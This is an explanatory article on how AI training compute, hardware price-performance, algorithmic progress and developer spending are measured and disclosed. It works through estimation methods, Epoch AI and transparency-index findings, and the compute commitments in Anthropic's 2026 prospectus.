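# Publishing measurements of AI compute, algorithmic progress and investment: uses, risks and whether secrecy is possible

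## What is measured, who publishes it and why publication is disputed

Developers of artificial intelligence improve their systems largely by using more computation, more and better data, more efficient methods, and more money to pay for these. Researchers call these the inputs to AI progress, as distinct from the outputs, which are what the finished systems can do. Since 2018 a fairly small number of people have measured the inputs and published the results. Legislators have written one of the figures into law, and forecasters extrapolate several others. Publication has become disputed because figures that help regulators anticipate advances in AI may also help companies make those advances sooner.

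Computation is the input that people count most exactly. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on decimal numbers. A model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and training adjusts those values until the model performs well. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train one model. A training run is one continuous process of training. It accounts for only part of a developer's computing, which also includes experiments, abandoned attempts and answering customers' requests, so anyone reading a published figure has to know which of these it covers. A law that uses training compute sets a compute threshold, an amount above which a rule or duty applies to a model or its developer.

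A given sum of money buys more AI performance each year because both chips and methods improve. Hardware price-performance is the number of operations per second that a chip delivers for each dollar it costs. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Jaime Sevilla, who directs the research organisation Epoch AI, told Filan in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* that training OpenAI's language model GPT-2 cost perhaps $100,000 in 2019, and that about five years later the researcher Andrej Karpathy trained an equivalent for some $700. Sevilla put the gain in hardware at around 35% a year, or a factor of four or five over five years. If the $100,000 guess is anywhere near right, most of the 140-fold saving came from better methods. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen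 base year, so ten times the physical compute with methods three times as efficient makes thirty times the effective compute.

The statistics cover two kinds of spending. Compute spending is what a developer pays to use computing capacity in a given period for research, training or serving customers. Capital expenditure is money spent on lasting assets such as data centres and chips, which a company records when it buys them. A developer that rents its chips from a cloud provider may have high compute spending but little capital expenditure. Data for language models is measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Researchers have recently begun to track another input, AI research automation, which is the share of the work of building AI that AI systems do themselves.

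### How public measurement began

Most later work starts from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), whose authors included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped to found the rival company Anthropic. The paper named algorithms, data and compute as the drivers of AI, and measured compute because the other two were difficult to track. It found that the training compute of the largest well-known systems had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is roughly tenfold a year and more than 300,000-fold in all. Doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law for computer chips, would have produced a sevenfold rise over the same period. Cheaper and faster chips explained some of the growth, but most of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and organisations being willing to pay for them.

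OpenAI estimated training compute in two ways. Where a paper described its system fully enough, OpenAI counted the operations needed for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples and of passes through the data. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed and the length of training, and assumed that the chips achieved about a third of that peak. Both methods can be used for AlexNet, the image-recognition network at the start of the 2012 trend. Its creators reported training it on two graphics chips for five to six days, which gives about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP (a 5 followed by 17 zeros). Counting the operations gives about 4.7 × 10¹⁷. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough for a quantity that had grown 300,000-fold.

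The chart could include only systems whose developers had published enough information for an estimate, and OpenAI checked most of the estimates with those developers.

Koehler, Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, asked Hernandez, another author, what the measurements were for. He thought that people who disagreed about the importance of AI were talking past each other, because some meant what systems could do at the time and others meant what they might do later. A politician or a student choosing a career had little means of judging between them. He thought a measured trend would at least give them shared evidence and something to extrapolate from, though he found AI progress less clear-cut than a firm's revenue and costs, and one of the fuzzier things he had ever tried to measure. His team also measured algorithmic progress in a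 companion paper, *AI and Efficiency*.

Epoch AI made this work a permanent occupation. Sevilla told Filan that he had grown frustrated with how rarely people used numbers when discussing AI, and that he and Pablo Villalobos had started recording the resources behind about a hundred important machine learning papers. Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch* introduced a founding team of seven, who aimed to investigate trends in machine learning and forecast transformative AI, meaning systems that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* dates the founding to April 2022 and lists a staff of 13 and $1.96 million from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. The list of papers has since become a public database of more than 3,700 models. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the page that collects this research, also included figures for chip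 shipments, data-centre capacity and the compute spending of Anthropic and OpenAI.

Doubts about Epoch's work date back to its founding. *Announcing Epoch* was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many users worry about the risks of AI. One commenter there argued for somewhat more openness, but acknowledged that Epoch and others in the field had to be mindful of how their research could do harm. Epoch has its own policy on what to publish.

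### What developers now withhold

Within a year of Epoch's founding, leading AI developers began to publish fewer figures about their models. OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023 with a technical report that omitted the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. Filan remarked to Sevilla that OpenAI "basically doesn't tell anyone how it made GPT-4". Sevilla agreed that frontier developers, the companies training models at or near the highest capability of the time, had grown more reluctant to share details. Epoch continued to estimate training compute from less reliable evidence: leaks, rumours, guesses about how many chips a company had, and comparisons of test scores with those of models whose compute it knew. It estimated that Google's Gemini Ultra took around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a figure Sevilla said could be wrong by a factor of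 five.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed survey of disclosure, scoring 13 companies on 100 indicators. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which other products can run.) Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated it as the current edition in October 2026. Nine of the indicators concern compute, including the number of operations (FLOP) in the final training run, the compute for the whole project including experiments, the type and amount of hardware, and the energy used. IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, met all nine. The Chinese developer DeepSeek met four, Google met one, and OpenAI and Anthropic met none. The only compute indicator that more than half of the companies met was naming who supplied the computing capacity.

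IBM and Writer were also the only developers to give the cost of their models. IBM estimated that Granite 3 8B, a small model, cost $10 million: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for trying out settings, $2 million for the final run of pre-training (the long first phase of training) and $2 million for later training and experiments. An outsider who knew only the cost of the final run would have known about only a fifth of the total. The index has no such breakdown for the models that matter most to the dispute. Wan and colleagues observe that developers disclose least about the models that, on Epoch's estimates, took the most compute.

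The headline scores are an imperfect guide to whether disclosure is getting worse. The average over all 100 indicators rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025. But the 2025 edition kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several others stricter, so some of that fall reflects a harder test. Specific cases are more informative. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed training compute of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 and no figure in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from the university centre behind the project, reports that 30% of the companies it approached agreed to report on themselves, down from 74% the year before. Meta issued no technical report for its flagship Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, and Google drew scrutiny from British lawmakers for releasing its Gemini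 2.5 documents late.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), draws on Epoch's database and finds the same pattern. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released highly resource-intensive models without disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code, and made the code open source for four.

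These gaps distort the historical record. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI warns that this probably understates the real growth because the largest developers have stopped reporting. Training compute has kept rising in the same database, since Epoch can estimate it without the developer's help. Some compute comparisons are still uncertain. For example, American models appear to use more compute than Chinese ones, but nobody outside the companies can fully confirm this while the American developers do not report their totals.

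### Four kinds of disclosure

Arguments about "publishing the numbers" tend to run together four acts that differ in who performs them and in what anyone learns.

A developer may publish its own figures, as IBM did with the $10 million. These are the most accurate figures available. The developer usually decides whether to release them, but the law sometimes requires disclosure, as with Anthropic's prospectus for investors.

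Outsiders can publish estimates without a company's permission. Epoch did so with its figure for Gemini Ultra and its count of roughly 800,000 TPUs (AI chips that Google designs) shipped by the manufacturer Broadcom in the third quarter of 2026. These estimates have a wider margin of error than Google's own figures would.

In confidential reporting, a developer gives a figure to a regulator or auditor who is not allowed to publish it. The Transparency Index scores developers only on information the public can find, so OpenAI's score of zero for compute does not reflect anything the company may tell governments in private.

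Finally, a developer may publish the training code, data recipe and techniques that produced the progress. Rivals can learn from these methods how to train a model, whereas a compute figure shows only how much compute the training took. Writer, for example, disclosed all the compute information the index covers but released no training code. Other companies release a model's weights, its finished parameter values, which lets anyone run the model but doesn't show how the developer made it. Full publication of methods is rare even among developers who call their models open. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, examined 16 notable releases and found none with the complete data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A public consortium in Switzerland came much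 closer to full publication, with a national model whose weights, data and training code anyone can copy.

The dispute is about what benefits and harms publication brings, and whether anyone could prevent it. The answers may differ between these acts of publication. On the first question, Sevilla told Filan that the world would be better off if companies were more public about the resources they use, but also that this information is of some use to their competitors. Most of the disagreement is about how much weight to give each of those points. The second question arises because a developer controls its own announcements but has much less control over what other people can work out.

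## How compute and hardware progress are measured

Developers and outsiders still estimate training compute by the two methods OpenAI used in 2018. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the uncertainty comes from the inputs.

### Counting from the model and counting from the chips

Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token. For each token, the chips multiply every parameter by some value and add the result to a running total, which takes two FLOP per parameter. They then work backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

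Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a fraction of the parameters are used for any one token. Only those parameters count when estimating training compute. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion per token, multiplying by the full trillion overstates its training compute twentyfold.

The formula also omits most of the computation for attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the ones before it. The omission is small for short texts, but this computation can grow with the square of the text's length. In September 2026 Epoch AI timed four models on long inputs. The wait for the first token grew quadratically for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol, and almost in proportion to length for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. The formula is probably less accurate for some developers' models than for others.

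Counting compute from the chips means multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and their utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed they achieve in useful work. Suppose that 20,000 chips run at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, and that each has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about that of NVIDIA's H100 with 16-bit numbers. They perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The same chips could have trained the 100-billion-parameter model above in about nine days.

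Utilisation stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and because faults interrupt long runs. Well-optimised workloads typically reach 35–50%, and poorly optimised ones as little as 10–20%. In its 2018 estimates, OpenAI assumed utilisation of a third, which was a reasonable guess when it knew nothing else about a run.

If a developer publishes enough for both calculations, readers can check one against the other. Suppose the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model reports that it used 5,000 of these chips for 30 days. At full speed the chips would have performed 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the model needed 6 × 10²⁴, so utilisation was about 46%, which is believable. A result of 120% would mean that at least one input was wrong, while 5% might mean either a wrong input or a run that had gone badly.

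### Where the inputs come from, and how errors multiply

The easiest input to find is peak speed, which manufacturers print in their datasheets. Epoch AI takes the figures in its hardware catalogue from these datasheets and the prices from news coverage and price archives, though it often has to leave fields blank. The parameter count is in the developer's technical report, or anyone can count the parameters if the developer has released the weights. The number of training tokens is harder to find because it can't be worked out from the finished weights. Developers that describe their hardware often give chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran, which covers two of the four hardware inputs.

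When a company doesn't report its compute, outsiders have to guess it from satellite images, building permits and how fast a model answers. Companies occasionally publish a related figure. OpenAI, for example, disclosed the total electric power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converted into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. This gives OpenAI's total computing capacity, but not how much of it went into any one model.

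Errors in these guesses multiply because the inputs are multiplied together. If each of the four hardware inputs is off by a factor of 1.5 in the same direction, the result is off by 1.5⁴, or about five. Independent errors partly cancel, so four of that size typically combine into an error of a factor of about 2.25. But the errors are often not independent. For example, an outsider who believes a false rumour about the size of a cluster may also use it to guess how long the run took. Sevilla's margin for Gemini Ultra, a factor of five, is what one would expect if several inputs were moderately wrong in the same direction. An error of that size hardly matters on a chart that spans many orders of magnitude, but it can easily put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold.

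Estimates of how many chips exist vary widely in reliability. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes one database of sales, drawn from financial reports and company disclosures, and another of imports, drawn from customs records. The sales estimates are fairly tight where a company reports its revenue. For the third quarter of 2024, Epoch AI put sales of NVIDIA's H100 and H200 at about 791,000, with a range of 676,000 to 930,000. Its estimates for Huawei's Ascend 910C in the same quarter ran from 6,250 to 25,000 around a central guess of 12,500, and it describes such intervals as "relatively unprincipled" because it lacks a revenue model. For Amazon's older Trainium and Inferentia chips, it entered 250,000 for each of the first three quarters of 2024 and marked the figure as speculative. NVIDIA accounts for more than 60% of the total computing power, so estimates of the world total are more reliable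 than the Huawei and Amazon figures may suggest.

Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same combined speed. An older NVIDIA A100 counts as about 0.3. The conversion matters more as chips differ more in speed. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, Google's TPU shipments through Broadcom rose by about 65% in units between the second and third quarters of 2026, but their computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because more of the chips were a faster type.

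### What a dollar of hardware buys

Hardware price-performance improves more slowly than chip speed, because faster chips also cost more. Epoch AI uses prices of $12,000 for an A100 and $25,000 for an H100. The H100 is about 3.2 times as fast but costs 2.1 times as much, so each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much speed.

Price-performance is harder to compare between makers. Google's TPU v6e has about 93% of the speed of an H100, and Epoch puts its late-2024 cost at about $4,060. Its apparent advantage of more than fivefold compares the cost of a chip Google designs for its own data centres with an NVIDIA price that includes a large profit margin. Neither figure includes the servers, network, building or electricity. Anyone comparing two published price-performance figures has to check whose price each uses and what that price includes.

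Epoch AI also calculates price-performance for the whole market. It divides the combined performance of all chips sold in a quarter by the amount buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. Widely sold chips therefore affect the result more than excellent chips that few people can buy. This measure is closer to what developers get for their money than a chart of each year's best chip.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months, or about 2.5x a year, while their hardware cost grew 1.9x a year. Performance per dollar therefore improved by about 30% a year, close to the 35% that Sevilla gave for hardware. Power needs doubled each year, so performance per watt improved by only about 25% a year.

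All of these comparisons depend on the number format. Chips store each number in a fixed number of bits. Using fewer bits makes numbers less precise but lets a chip perform more operations per second. Halving the number of bits often doubles the peak speed. The gain can be much larger when a chip has special circuits for the shorter format. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimated, from limited data, that such circuits ran 16-bit calculations about ten times as fast as ordinary circuits ran 32-bit ones.

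Manufacturers tend to advertise a chip's speed in whichever number format gives the highest figure. NVIDIA advertises up to 50 petaflops (5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second) for its new Rubin chip, using 4-bit numbers and assuming sparsity, which means that the chip can skip certain zeros in the calculation. Rubin looks about 50 times as fast as the H100 if this figure is compared with the H100's 16-bit figure. Part of that gain comes from the change of format, and developers who train in 8-bit or 16-bit numbers would not get that part. Gains from using fewer bits are also limited, since there aren't many left to remove.

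### Why peak speed misleads for inference

Inference, the running of a finished model to answer requests, uses chips differently from training. The model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 100 billion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, fills 100 gigabytes. A chip that reads 5 terabytes a second can read the whole model 50 times a second, so it can write 50 tokens a second for one user. At two FLOP per parameter per token, this takes 10¹³ FLOP per second, which is 1% of the peak speed of a chip rated at 10¹⁵. A chip with ten times the peak speed but the same memory speed would be no faster at this task.

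Operators avoid much of this by serving many users together, so that reading the parameters once produces a token for each user. But the chip also stores intermediate results for each user's text and has to read each user's results separately. When the texts are long, these results fill the memory and limit how many users a chip can serve at once. Large models also run across several chips, which have to exchange results for every token.

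Memory used to improve more slowly than computing speed. In *Trends in machine learning hardware*, Epoch AI found that computing speed doubled about every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read its memory) doubled about every four. Chip designers have since put more effort into memory and the links between chips. NVIDIA says its Rubin chip has up to 288 gigabytes of memory and 22 terabytes per second of bandwidth, and that peak compute alone is not enough for agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps).

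*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP per second. The index estimates how many requests a chip could serve at once in a typical agent workload (ixbt.com, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026). Each request has 262,000 tokens already in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones. On this measure, NVIDIA's GB300 has eight times the capacity of the H200, a much bigger lead than it has in peak 8-bit speed.

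Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies the index to all the AI chips sold so far. From the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, their modelled inference capacity grew 4.6x, while their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6x. Most of the difference comes from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300. By mid-2026, ixbt.com reports, Blackwell chips made up half of the world's peak speed but 73% of its capacity for agents. Per unit of peak speed, they had about 2.7 times the modelled inference capacity of all other chips.

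The index still models what hardware could do, without accounting for how mature the software is or how efficient a particular AI model is. When Epoch tested it with the Chinese model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered only about half the predicted throughput. The growth rate would be unaffected if every chip fell short by half, but 4.6x is too high if new chips fall further short than old ones, perhaps because engineers have had less time to tune software for them. Epoch's 90% range of 4.2x to 5.1x doesn't account for this possibility, because it covers uncertainty about how many chips of each kind companies have shipped, not whether the index compares them correctly.

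Benchmarks and company claims give still other ratios. The trade news site Forkast reports a benchmark in which a rack of 72 GB300s ran about 91,500 agents per megawatt of power, about 20 times as many as H200s. NVIDIA claims that Rubin does up to ten times more agent work per unit of energy than Blackwell, whereas Epoch's index puts the gain per chip at about 2.2x. These figures use different denominators and workloads, and the larger ones come from tests or claims in which the maker has an interest in a good result. A forecast can use a figure like "ten times faster" only if the denominator and the task are specified.

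### How fast the quantities are growing

The rates below measure different things, and people often quote one as if it were another.

| Quantity | Growth | Period | Uncertainty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | about 5x a year | since 2020 | 90% interval of 4x to 6x | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter | about 2.5x a year | since 2024 | possible further slowing, not statistically significant | Epoch AI |
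| Installed capacity, peak 8-bit speed | 2.6x | year to mid-2026 | depends on estimated chip sales | Li |
| Installed capacity, agentic inference | 4.6x | year to mid-2026 | 90% range of 4.2x to 5.1x | ixbt.com |
| Record capacity of a single data centre | doubles every 7 months, or about 3.3x a year | since August 2024 | rests on a handful of sites | Epoch AI |
| Performance per chip in leading AI supercomputers | 1.6x a year | up to 2025 | sample covers 10–20% of capacity | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |

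The two ends of the interval for training compute lead to very different totals over several years, because growth compounds. At 4x a year, compute rises about 1,000-fold in five years, and at 6x about 7,800-fold. The interval also covers only the average rate in the past. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is still that of xAI's Grok 4, which came out in July 2025 and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the trend had continued, the largest run by November 2026 would be roughly seven to twelve times bigger. But that figure is an extrapolation, and nobody outside the companies can confirm that such a run has taken place.

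Training compute has grown about twice as fast as the supply of new chips. Developers can keep that up only by using a larger share of the world's chips for one run, running them for longer, or getting more computation out of each chip. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, and a share of that size can double only about twice before it reaches 100%. Epoch AI argues that for scaling to continue, the world would have to build computing capacity faster. It thinks this would take dramatic economic changes, because capital expenditure on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

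Chip sales show no sign of that acceleration so far. New capacity grew roughly 6x in 2023, when the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for H100s, and has grown about 2.5x a year since. An older Epoch AI figure of 3.3x a year, which still circulates, is for total capacity since 2022 and so includes the rush. There is a hint of further slowing, but Epoch AI notes that it may only be a pause between chip generations, because NVIDIA had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin in its quarter ending in July 2026.

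Growth in inference capacity will probably slow as well. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much inference capacity as those sold a year earlier, while total installed capacity grew 4.6x. If additions grow more slowly than the total, the total's growth rate falls towards theirs. The step from the H200 to the GB300 was also unusually large, and Epoch's figure for the next step is much smaller, at 2.2x.

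### What a training figure leaves out

The formula 6 × parameters × tokens suited models that learned almost everything in one pass through a large body of text. Developers now also use compute in several other ways, and published figures for training compute leave out much of it.

Reinforcement learning is the most important of these within training itself. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the more successful behaviour more likely. Generating the attempts takes two FLOP per parameter for each token, and training on them takes about six. Outsiders seldom know how many tokens this involved, so they can usually use the formula only for pre-training compute. An estimate based on the number of chips and how long they ran would include reinforcement learning if the dates covered it. However,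 generating text uses chips less fully than training does, for the memory reasons given above, so assuming 40% utilisation would give too high a figure.

The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch observes that this acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which write out their working at length before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning, though the timing doesn't prove that either caused it. Someone who tracked only training compute, which grew at a steady 5x a year, would not have expected capabilities to speed up.

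When a model is trained on synthetic data, which is material written by another model, part of the computation behind it was done by that other model. The same is true of distillation, in which a small student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a large teacher. Suppose a teacher using 500 billion parameters per token writes a trillion tokens, and a student with 10 billion parameters learns from them. Training the student takes 6 × 10²² FLOP. Writing the text takes 10²⁴ FLOP, about 17 times as much, and training the teacher takes even more. Counting only the student's own training makes it look as if the student needed very little compute. Adding all of the teacher's training isn't obviously right either, since the totals would then count a teacher with ten students ten times. Neither convention is neutral, so a figure for a distilled model means little unless its publisher states which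 convention it follows.

Estimates of training runs also leave out a large amount of compute used for experiments, which Epoch AI regards as essential to them. The final pre-training run accounted for only a fifth of the cost of IBM's Granite model, and the share may be far smaller at a frontier developer. At 40% utilisation, the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch attributes to OpenAI would perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, some 40 times the largest known training run. A good part of that compute serves customers, but exactly how much is not public.

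Some research compute is now used to run coding agents rather than to train models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of these agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, had recently been doubling roughly every month. If agents help find better methods, the compute they use contributes to the next model without being part of its training run.

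Training compute doesn't measure how much computation a model uses to answer, which can vary widely. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP to write 500 tokens and 10¹⁶ to write 50,000, and on hard problems the longer attempt is often much better. The total computation used to generate text can also overtake training fairly quickly. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token and generating text takes about two, so a model trained on 10 trillion tokens will have used as much computation generating text as in training once it has written 30 trillion. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Two companies with identical training figures may therefore offer systems of quite different ability, depending on how many chips each has available to serve customers.

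## How spending is measured and what investors must be told

Spending is a cruder measure than FLOP, but it covers more. A developer's accounts record what it spends on chips for training models, running experiments (even failed ones) and serving customers. Figures for training compute leave out the last two. Accounts are also harder to keep private, because a company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to publish them.

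### Counting the same chips more than once

Suppose a cloud company buys 100,000 H100s at $25,000 each and rents them to a developer for three years at $2 per chip-hour. The cloud company records capital expenditure of $2.5 billion. The developer's compute spending is about $1.75 billion a year. By signing the contract, the developer also promises to pay about $5.3 billion for future capacity, which is called a purchase commitment. If it uses all the chips for 90 days to train one model, that training run costs about $430 million.

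All four figures are correct, but adding them up to get roughly $10 billion counts some of the same spending more than once. The developer pays a total of $5.3 billion over the three years, which already includes each year's rent and the training run, and the cloud company recovers the price of its chips from that rent. Anyone who totals "AI investment" from company announcements can easily make this mistake, because the owner of the chips and the company renting them usually announce their figures separately.

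SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, had AI capital expenditure of $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.72 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1* (2026). In May, Anthropic agreed to rent some of SpaceX's computing capacity for $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. Adding Anthropic's rent to SpaceX's capital expenditure would count many of the same machines twice.

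Borrowing can make the same spending appear in several companies' accounts. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), which relays a report in Fortune, describes a $63 billion deal in which three banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that buys chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic. One set of equipment can appear as the banks' lending, the new company's capital expenditure, Broadcom's sales and Anthropic's lease obligations. Broadcom has also promised to cover part of the lenders' loss, up to about $43 billion, if Anthropic fails to pay.

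Some of the money also returns to the companies that provided it. Broadcom may lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to help with its lease payments, through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can turn into shares. Adding the funds Anthropic raised to the value of the compute it bought with them would count that money twice.

The companies that own most of the data centres have the largest capital expenditure. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) puts the four companies' combined plans after their first-quarter results at $725 billion, 77% above the $410 billion of 2025. Amazon has since raised its plan to about $220 billion, according to Fortune's *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (2026), and Google's parent company, Alphabet, has raised its plan to $195–205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's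 *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026). These totals cover whole companies, so Amazon's also includes warehouses. They also include data centres that Anthropic and other developers will pay to use, so developers' compute spending can't simply be added to them.

### What Anthropic spends on compute

Anthropic's spending is the best documented of any frontier developer's. The company published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. A prospectus describes a company's business, finances and risks to potential investors. In the United States it is part of a registration statement called Form S-1, which the company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

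Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) combined figures from the S-1 with estimates of its own:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | S-1 |
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | S-1 |
| Serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | S-1 |
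| Free access to Claude | at most $119 million | at most $640 million | estimate |
| Training, research and internal use | at least $1.20 billion | at least $5.93 billion | estimate |

The last row is the compute bill minus the two rows above it. Tom's Hardware treats both of those rows as maximums, so the remainder is a minimum. The remainder also includes Anthropic's own use of Claude, so not all of it was spent on developing models. The cost of serving customers grew 2.3x in a year, while the remainder grew almost 5x and rose from about half of all compute spending to two-thirds.

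Anthropic reported that demand exceeded its available compute throughout the period, so it might have spent more on serving customers if it had had more chips. It runs all its compute as one shared resource and doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. An investor learns what Anthropic paid for compute, but not how many chips of each kind it used, how much power they drew or what any one model cost.

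Anthropic's spending on compute is rising quickly. It spent $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). Subtracting that from the first-half total leaves about $3.3 billion for the first quarter. In all of 2025 it spent $7.3 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal figure quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

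Anthropic's losses are a poor guide to its spending. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* (2026) reports a net loss of about $104 billion for the nine months to the end of September. About $94.3 billion of that came from Anthropic's convertible notes and similar instruments, which rose in value as the company did. Accounting rules treat that rise as a loss, although no money left the company. Its operating loss, which excludes these changes in value, was about $1.26 billion.

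### Converting dollars into FLOP

The estimate of $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use can be converted into computation with three assumptions: a price of $2 per chip-hour, a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 40% utilisation. The money would buy about 3 billion chip-hours. Each chip performs 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, in an hour, so the total is about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

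That is roughly eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of. Anthropic could have run up the same bill with one enormous run, 20 moderate ones or thousands of small experiments, so the total doesn't show that any single run was even as large as Grok 4's. Under these assumptions, a single run could have used at most about 6.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, even if Anthropic had spent its whole $8.95 billion on it.

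The ceiling depends on the assumed price, which can be checked against figures SpaceX has published. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the $1.25 billion a month pays for access to about 325,000 NVIDIA GPUs, the type of chip that includes the H100. With 730 hours in a month, that is about $5.30 per GPU-hour, though the fee also covers the accompanying ordinary processors, storage and networking. At this price, $5.93 billion would buy only 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP from chips of the assumed speed. If the chips were two and a half times as fast, it would again buy about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

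The SpaceX price can't have applied to much of Anthropic's spending in that half-year, because the contract began in May at a reduced fee. Anthropic also uses Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and AMD's GPUs, which differ in speed and price. And part of the computation was inference by Anthropic's own staff, which tends to use less of a chip's peak speed than training does. The true total could plausibly be two or three times higher or lower than 4 × 10²⁷. The conversion can show whether a developer could have afforded a claimed training run, but a regulator can't use it to determine whether a particular model crossed a compute threshold.

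### The missing total

Anthropic has promised to pay for far more compute than it yet uses. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reported that the total was "redacted" in the prospectus of 26 October. That was the wrong word, because Anthropic still had to fill in the figure. Tom's Hardware described the total, the table of contractual obligations and the third-quarter revenue as blank, and expected an amendment to supply them before Anthropic set its share price. One update gave the commitments as $895.4 billion. The amendment of 10 November gave $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), and the final prospectus repeated that figure. Investors therefore had the total nine days before the shares began trading.

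Journalists had meanwhile made tallies of their own. The first came from Reuters, which saw a confidential draft of the prospectus in September and whose report appears in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026). The totals differ by up to a factor of two:

| Total | What it counts | Basis | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $450 billion | cloud computing agreements | draft prospectus | Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi |
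| At least $518 billion | contracts with six suppliers | confidential draft, 29 September | Reuters, carried by CNA |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of agreements, plus $125–150 billion of reserved capacity | prospectus | Fortune, relayed by UA.News |
| $782–807 billion | all the deals that Anthropic named with an amount | S-1 of 26 October | Tom's Hardware |
| Up to $807 billion | fixed and potential spending | 26 October | MarketWatch, cited by IBTimes UK |
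| $900.9 billion | purchase commitments and leases | amendment of 10 November | Observer |

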